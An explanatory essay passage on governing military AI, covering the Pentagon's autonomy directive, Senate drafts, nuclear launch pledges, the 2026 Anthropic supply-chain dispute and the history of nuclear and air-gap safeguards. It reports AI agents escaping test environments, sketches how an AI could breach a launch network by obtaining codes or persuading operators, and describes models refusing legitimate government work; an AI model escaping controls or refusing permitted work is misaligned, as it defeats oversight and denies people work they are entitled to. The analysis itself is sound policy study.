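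The fifth step may cause trouble with AI. The Department of War wants the newest models within 30 days of release, so a weapon that relied on one could get a different model several times a year. Each time, someone would have to decide whether the new model differs "substantially" from the old one. The directive requires tests after any change but gives no measure of what counts as substantial. An official under pressure to field the update has a reason to find the difference small.

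The directive openly balances safety against mission objectives. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting those objectives, and it rules out reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Critics find the review process hard to judge from outside because the department discloses little about individual reviews. The deputy secretary can also waive reviews for urgent military need.

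### The Senate's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of this policy into law. Its draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the existing review a legal requirement, so that a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today reports.

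The draft's firmest provision would forbid the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would be binding, unlike the view Congress expressed in the 2025 act. It would cover only that decision, as the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

For other weapons, the draft would impose engineering requirements. Systems would have to allow human supervision and include a means to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A drone that takes its targets from a remote model, for example, would need a channel for an abort command, software that obeys the command at every stage of flight, a way for a pilot to take over if the model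 failed, and enough storage to preserve the images and outputs that led to each target.

The nuclear clause does not specify a technical safeguard. The department could comply with an air gap around the launch network, a human-held key, or only an instruction that a person must decide. These options give very different levels of protection, and legislators who wanted the strongest would have to name it in the statute.

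Senator Adam Schiff's separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), does name some designs. It would require armed unmanned platforms to be built so that, if communications fail, they do not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already chosen. A jammed drone could finish attacking the truck its operator picked but could not select another target. That would remove much of the appeal of edge deployment. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar clause for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but the 2023 version dropped it. The department made that change in a public document, as defenders of rules would wish, but did not need a vote to do so.

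Schiff's bill also shows how hard it is to choose the right person to hold responsible. It would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement, however much AI contributed to the choice of target. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For a small drone, that could be a general hundreds of kilometres away who never heard of the strike. The commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". A general could do that for a policy on drone strikes, but hardly for every strike.

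Seemingly minor drafting choices can change which weapons a rule covers. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets by itself. Schiff's definition covers a weapon that can identify, select *or* engage them, which would include many more systems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. A physical lock avoids this problem because it blocks a system regardless of how the system is defined.

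Someone also has to enforce the features that a statute requires. The Senate draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show over time whether the required features work. The same bill has a section on streamlining approvals for cross-domain solutions, the gateways that connect networks of different classification. Depending on that section's details, Congress could require stronger controls on weapons while making it easier to connect the networks around them.

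### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026 none of the Senate committee's text was law. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, in a largely party-line vote. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to begin debate on the committee's version, which needed 60 votes, had failed by 50 votes to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats withheld their votes over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the AI provisions. Those provisions came largely from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

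Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that members of both chambers were negotiating a final text by November. The House version contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which may have a better chance of surviving because it overlaps with the Senate's repository. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the future of the whole bill uncertain. If Congress does not finish by early January 2027, the bill lapses and the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, has to start again.

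A Pentagon memo of 3 December set out steps to establish a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by the following October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Unless Congress acts first, the people who build that command will work under the directive and whatever replaces it.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

A national law binds only one country's forces. The United States is still in danger if it keeps AI away from nuclear launch but a rival automates its own, so several governments have made promises to each other. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain promised that June to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons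 however it used AI. France joined both countries in a paper for that summer's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing all three to human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use.

The word "informing" makes these promises broader than they may look. Software used to warn a president of incoming missiles does not launch weapons, but it is critical to the decision to launch them. On a natural reading, the three governments promised to keep people involved in the warning process too, although they did not say how many people or what those people would have to check.

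China made a narrower commitment. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement did not cover the warnings and assessments that shape that decision. It was a line in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, and it created no treaty, definition of control or procedure for raising a complaint.

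Governments have found it hard to turn such statements into stronger commitments. In February 2023 the United States included the three-country wording on nuclear weapons in a proposed declaration on military AI, but the version it opened for other states to endorse that November had no nuclear clause. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, encouraging nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and to say so in their policies. More than 110 states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against. A broader resolution on military AI, adopted in December 2024, had affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. Both resolutions are recommendations, so they created no enforceable duty even for the states that voted for them.

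The case for making promises anyway is that officials can cite them. A general who wants to connect a model to the launch network has to explain why the country should break its promise, and diplomats can ask a rival what it has done to keep its own. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements now have to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For example, two states could each promise that no software can transmit a launch order without codes entered by two people. Both states would understand what that promise forbids, so it would be easier to break knowingly than through gradual, unnoticed changes.

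### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have been longer and more detailed. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026.

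Under the group's draft, states would prohibit systems that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate the rest by requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, forty-two states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. No treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude one by 2026.

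Much of the disagreement, as in Washington, is over the words "judgment" and "control". The United States has long preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise beforehand by choosing the type of target, the area and the time, and then letting the weapon work alone. "Control" suggests that somebody can still intervene during the attack, which requires a link to the weapon and an operator who is watching. The choice of word therefore determines whether a treaty would require such a link.

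### Why rivals cannot easily check

Inspectors could verify older arms treaties because missiles are large objects whose function doesn't change. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until February 2026, each side could watch the other's silos by satellite and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. But a missile under human control looks the same as one that an AI system can launch, because the difference is in the software, wiring and habits of the crew.

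Letting a rival inspect the software would be of limited use. The host would have to reveal how its command network works, which could help the rival attack it. Inspectors would also need proof that the code they had read was the code running on the real machines, and the equipment that reported this would belong to the host. Even if that equipment reported accurately, the proof would cover only the day of the visit. An air gap is a little easier to verify because inspectors can trace the cables in a room, but they cannot show that no other cable exists elsewhere in the country.

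A promise of human control is harder still to verify, because it concerns how people will behave in a crisis that has not happened. Even with an officer at every console, the officers might approve whatever the system recommends. The Soviet Perimeter system shows how much a state can conceal, since the Soviets built it in the 1980s and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Its purpose was to allow retaliation even if a first strike had killed the Soviet leaders. Once activated, it used sensors to detect nuclear explosions and checked for loss of contact with the high command, after which a small crew in a bunker could order a launch.

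Several researchers have proposed ways to check compliance without reading a rival's code. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), suggest restricting features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical characteristics or its behaviour. For example, states might ban armed drones below a certain size, on the assumption that swarms of small drones would have to be autonomous. Such a rule would be easier to check, but it would also ban some harmless designs and permit some dangerous ones. They also discuss intrusive inspections and limits on computing hardware.

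Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check past strikes in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It works like a sealed envelope:

1. For each attack, the weapon system stores a record of what the operator saw and did.
2. A computer calculates a short code from the record, called a hash. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash.
3. The state promptly deposits the hash with an international body, which cannot reconstruct the record from it.
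4. If another state alleges that a machine chose the target, the accused state shows the record to investigators, who check it against the deposited hash.

The state keeps its secrets unless someone challenges it, and it can't rewrite the record afterwards. It could still leave an attack out of the system or stage the operator's part in advance. The record would also show that a person pressed a button, but not how carefully they had thought about it. The Senate draft's requirement to record target data and logic would produce much of the information for such a scheme, although the committee wrote it for American overseers. The method is of little use for nuclear launch, where an investigation would come too late.

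A more modest approach is to reduce the harm that mistrust can do. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposed confidence-building measures, which are steps that lower the risk of war without proving compliance. One was an agreement on how states' autonomous vehicles should behave around each other's forces, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A ship's captain can see whether a rival's drone keeps its distance, even without knowing what software it runs.

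States have some reason to keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons even if nobody can verify it. Leaders usually want to decide for themselves whether their country starts a nuclear war, and an AI system that could launch without them would threaten their own power as well as the enemy, so they have less reason to cheat than they would under a limit on warheads. This incentive weakens when leaders fear that a surprise attack could kill them before they give an order, the fear that led the Soviets to build Perimeter. Helping leaders and their communications survive a first strike could therefore do more for human control than another joint statement.

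## The case for letting the state alone set the limits, and the 2026 dispute with Anthropic

States limit their own conduct through directives, statutes and treaties. In 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to hold the US military to two more limits. It supplied its Claude models on condition that nobody used them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War answered that a supplier should not set such conditions.

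The department's case starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to pay for it, and military courts can imprison officers who break the law of war. Nobody elects the executives of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic accepted much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

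A military also needs models it can depend on. Suppose an operations staff has relied on a model for a year to read intercepted messages. During an evacuation under fire, an officer asks it which road is clear of gunmen, and the model declines because the messages describe killings. The staff then has minutes to do the work by hand, using skills it may have stopped practising. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department told the courts a refusal during active operations could cost lives. A contract term could cause delay even if the model never refused, because a contractor unsure whether an operation breached the vendor's terms might stop to ask a lawyer.

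Separate company limits would also create a practical problem. If each of the eight companies on the department's classified networks had its own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to remember which list applied to which tool.

The obvious reply is that armed forces already buy products with limits attached. Aircraft makers, for example, specify a maximum load, and this isn't usually treated as a veto over air operations. Anthropic similarly defended its limit on autonomous weapons as a statement of what Claude could do reliably. The department can still overrule a maker's advice after its own tests, but it should want to hear it. The surveillance limit was harder to defend this way because it rested largely on a view of what the law ought to forbid, which in a democracy is normally a question for legislators.

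### The "any lawful use" clause

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the department's position a purchasing rule on 9 January 2026, in the same AI strategy memorandum that calls for new models within 30 days of release. Under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", the memorandum directs the department to use models free of usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. It also requires "any lawful use" language in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

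The clause replaces a vendor's list of forbidden uses with a single test, whether the use is lawful. Under Anthropic's terms, an officer who wanted Claude to select targets on its own also had to check whether the contract allowed it. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, so the clause would allow many uses that Anthropic's terms excluded. The department's own lawyers would usually decide whether a use was lawful. If the department later relaxed the directive, the vendor would have no say in the new uses.

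The clause applies to the contract rather than the model, so a company could accept it in full and still deliver a model that declines some lawful requests because of its training.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By then Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

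The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform and the department asked to be allowed to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the department that the company based these limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose. Better test results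 might therefore have settled the argument over weapons, but probably not the one over surveillance.

The department grew more suspicious of Anthropic after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to its technology's use in the operation, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had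 done to stop that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's contractors. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

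These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. A defender could say that the product was valuable and the supplier unreliable, but a government that truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

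Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the sides were "very close" to a deal. In the email, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael asked for one more change, to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in language on surveillance. Anthropic received notice of the designations that day.

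| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | The appeals court's majority said no, its dissenter yes |
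| Court that reviewed the designation | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and that the company had no control over deployed models, which undercut the government's account of the danger.

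Michael had warned of the opposite in his four-page risk memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He repeated the warning in a declaration to the court on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

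Lin found that this fear lacked support as well. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department decides when to install it. Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so they don't rule out a hidden fault. But the same is true of other companies' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

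The government's best concrete example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

The incident supports the department on one point, since it shows that training can block legitimate government work even when nobody decided to block it. But it is poor evidence against Anthropic's two restrictions, because disease control involves neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, and an "any lawful use" clause would not have made the commercial model answer.

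Lin held that § 3252 applies to covert acts such as hacking, not to a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters described none. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company.

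Finally, Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Michael had complained in his memo that the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ruling did not oblige the department to buy Claude. Lin stressed that it could choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

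### The appeals court's ruling

The designation under § 4713 went to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

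In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Under the statute, a supply-chain risk exists if anybody could "manipulate" how a product is designed or runs, and thereby "deny" its function.
2. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and this shapes what the product does.
3. To "manipulate" a product does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
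4. Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, but the department will need newer ones, and Anthropic trains each of those. The department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
5. Hegseth could therefore reasonably fear that a future Claude would decline work that the department considered both lawful and necessary.

The fourth step is the strongest part of the opinion. It identifies a power that a vendor has even without a kill switch, because a customer who depends on upgrades also depends on whoever trains them. As evidence of refusals, the majority cited questions that Claude had declined to answer at one agency. The record also described refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

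The fifth step gives the department only limited support. As Steptoe explains, the court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not find that Claude had endangered an operation.

Hegseth also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic objected afterwards and the department rejected its objections on 3 June. This test is generous, because an official who has already announced a decision on social media may be less willing to change it than one who hears the objections first.

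The two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive. In the passage published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas notes that Anthropic had argued for AI safety limits for years without penalty. The department acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin gave more weight to the complaints about the press and to the negotiations that continued after the designation.

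The courts differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempted boycott, which are hard to explain as the end of a contract negotiation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which the refused contract term more plausibly explains.

### The dissent and the rehearing petition

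Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean it to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

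Her concern extends well beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also "deny" a function. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but the majority's deference makes that requirement a modest obstacle.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the odds may be better here because of the dissent, the conflict with the California court and the novelty of the questions (*Supply Chain Risk Designation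 Upheld*, 2026). On 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

In the meantime, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. News reports in the California record say that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring, after Hegseth had called the company a security risk.

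### Limits in a model and limits in a contract

The D.C. Circuit's reading makes it legally risky for a company to train its limits into a model. Training looks like a safer way to make limits last than a contract, since a trained refusal doesn't depend on the customer's goodwill. But if training is manipulation, a refusal that works reliably clearly denies a function. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that ordinary training and safety guardrails, as well as contractual use restrictions, can now qualify as manipulation.

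A limit written only in a contract has the same problem. Anthropic's contractual restrictions could not have stopped a strike, but they started the dispute, and the company's refusal to delete them led to the exclusion. Its control over training then provided much of the legal basis for the designation.

OpenAI runs its models for the department in the cloud, behind filters it can update, which gives it more technical power over a working model than Anthropic had. On the majority's reasoning, that arrangement could also count as a supply-chain risk. The important difference is that the department agreed to it. The supply-chain statute allows an exclusion but never requires one, so a vendor's built-in limits are secure only while the department accepts them. A later secretary who disliked OpenAI's filters could presumably cite the same statute.

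A vendor can still decline to sell, which keeps its own model out of uses it objects to unless the government tries to compel it under the Defense Production Act. But the department can turn to another supplier.

The rulings do not affect the military's own barriers. If the military orders a keyed switch in a drone's release circuit, the switch is not a supplier's manipulation. Congress could also make a limit binding on every supplier's model, because a use that a statute forbids is no longer a "lawful use". If the Senate committee's ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons became law, it would apply under every "lawful use" contract without any supplier having to ask for it.

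### Who checks the state

The argument for state control assumes that the law already sets adequate limits and that someone outside the department will enforce them, both of which are doubtful for military AI. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that one official can replace. The department's lawyers interpret it, most of its use is secret, and people harmed by a strike abroad can rarely sue in an American court. Anthropic's terms were among the few limits that the department could not rewrite by itself.

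Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, argued in a brief supporting the rehearing that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The dispute also gives some direct evidence of how the department checks itself under pressure. Hegseth announced the result on Friday 27 February, and Michael's risk assessment is dated the following Monday. Congress had required steps before a designation to make officials think first, but they became paperwork for a decision already made. At a hearing in California, the judge asked whether the government could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer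 yes or no.

Defenders of the department can answer that outside checks worked. Lin blocked the government-wide ban within a month, and Congress can still legislate. They can also say that a vendor makes a poor inspector, since Anthropic could not see the prompts that the military sent to Claude, and its executives could have dropped the restrictions at any time, for money or under threat, without asking the public.

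Those weaknesses are good reasons not to rely on a company as the main check on the military, but they do not show that the department needs no check. Unlike Anthropic, an inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the logs would have a public mandate and could see how the military uses the models.

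## How well technical barriers have held

Technical barriers are meant to prevent misuse, whereas inspecting logs only detects it afterward. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of whether such barriers work.

An American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and must never detonate otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the arsenal. The two requirements conflict because every lock that engineers add is another part that can jam when a crew has a valid order.

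The handbook also limits the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash or a lightning strike. Engineers can't measure such small probabilities directly, so they rely on analysis and on tests of individual parts. A senior safety official at an American weapons laboratory wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The quotation comes from a once-secret history published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that gets government records declassified.

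### Locks, sensors and parts that fail on purpose

The coded lock was developed out of concern about allies as well as enemies. Around 1960, inspectors visited allied air bases in Europe where foreign pilots sat in aircraft loaded with working American bombs. At one base, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission, but a weapons scientist on the visit told him to shoot the bomb instead.

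The first coded locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later models take codes of up to twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. An intruder with ten tries has about one chance in 100 billion of guessing a random twelve-digit code. Without a limit on attempts, a machine trying a million codes a second would get through all of them in under twelve days. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass it should ruin the weapon.

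Coded locks guard against people. Other parts guard against accidents, and in a modern weapon they work roughly like this:

1. A barrier surrounds the components that set off the explosion and keeps out stray electricity, including lightning.
2. A switch called a strong link blocks the path through the barrier. It opens for one particular pattern of long and short pulses, which the weapon does not store and a person has to supply. Any other pattern makes the switch lock in its safe position.
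3. A second strong link opens only after sensors have measured the flight that the weapon's designers expected. A missile warhead, for example, should undergo the acceleration of launch, then free fall, then the drag of re-entry.
4. A weak link, which is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, sits near the strong links and fails before they do. By the time a fire is hot enough to destroy a strong link, it has already disabled the weapon.

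Barriers that prevent accidents do not necessarily prevent misuse. The pulse pattern has to be unlike anything lightning could produce, but it doesn't have to be secret. Flight sensors would not help against a false launch order, because the missile would fly normally. If an AI system reached a launch network, the useful barriers would be the codes and signals that a person has to supply, and these would fail if the system could obtain them or persuade someone to enter them.

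Not every weapon has every safety feature, because designers trade safety against performance. The armed forces also did not always welcome these features. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the safety and arming parts of American weapons, called its flight sensors "goofproofers" when it first explained them to the military, and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

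### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The twisting bomb bay pulled a safety pin out of one bomb, which then went through nearly the whole sequence of a deliberate drop. It generated its own power, opened its parachute, ran its timer and, on hitting the ground, sent the signal to fire. A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe" and stopped the signal.

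In 1969, Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, assessed the 1961 accident in a document that became public in 2013. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safeguards on the bomb. One did not work in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". Jones concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for bombers that flew on constant alert.

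The second bomb's parachute never opened, so its arming sequence stopped early and it did not come close to detonating. But the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) shows that the impact turned its switch from "safe" to "armed". The impact also broke the switch's contacts. So the type of safeguard that had just prevented a four-megaton explosion failed, in a sense, in the same accident.

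*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which the laboratory's engineers say that some people could argue the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that all but one switch operated. The engineers add that the same kind of switch had operated inadvertently in 30-odd other incidents. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this, because the film doesn't give the number of switches that behaved properly. Still, a switch with that history is a poor final safeguard, and luck probably contributed to the outcome.

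In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate first. Jones also counted four safeguards, but the aircraft's break-up defeated two of them. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. They cannot keep a fire from reaching every part of a bomb, so they include a weak link, a part designed to fail in the fire and disable the bomb before the locks are destroyed.

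### Known faults and slow repairs

Sandia knew about weaknesses in the arsenal long before the military fixed them. In 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed to be retired or modified. Sandia staff showed officials a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, and some officials were furious. The National Security Archive reports that the response was "mostly delaying actions".

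Studies in the following years named four weapons that needed urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that there was time for more studies because no weapon had ever detonated by accident. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, yet a Sandia review in 1987 still listed the same four as a concern. In a separate case, the defence secretary banned one suspect missile from bombers on peacetime alert in 1990, but only after a senator's interest, testimony to Congress and a newspaper exposé.

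Coded locks spread slowly too. In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller American nuclear weapons abroad still had no locks, and it took two more years to fit them.

No American nuclear weapon is known to have produced an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, despite dozens of crashes, fires and falls. In 1964 a warhead dropped about 75 feet to the floor of its silo in South Dakota, and investigators found no sign that any of its electrical parts had activated. This is good evidence that simple physical barriers work against accidents. There is much less evidence about how they hold up against determined attackers, because no attempt to force a coded lock is publicly known.

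### Malware on isolated networks

Barriers protecting computer networks have faced determined attackers and have held less well. William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defence, disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that malicious software had entered American military networks in 2008. It came from an infected flash drive plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and it spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives, and the clean-up took more than a year.

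Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though they had no internet connection. It made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, although neither has confirmed this.

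In both attacks, people carried the software across the air gap during ordinary work. Stuxnet's makers had written its instructions in advance, so it needed no live contact with them. An air gap would therefore stop an AI planning assistant from sending a release command, but the assistant could still affect a weapon through something it had produced earlier, such as code that a technician later installs on the isolated side.

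Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that AI agents also got out of test environments in 2026. It covers incidents with Anthropic's own models and mentions a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left an environment connected to the internet, so not every case involved a broken barrier. The testers were relying on isolation that they did not have, as were the officers who trusted their classified networks in 2008.

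### Audits of weapon cybersecurity

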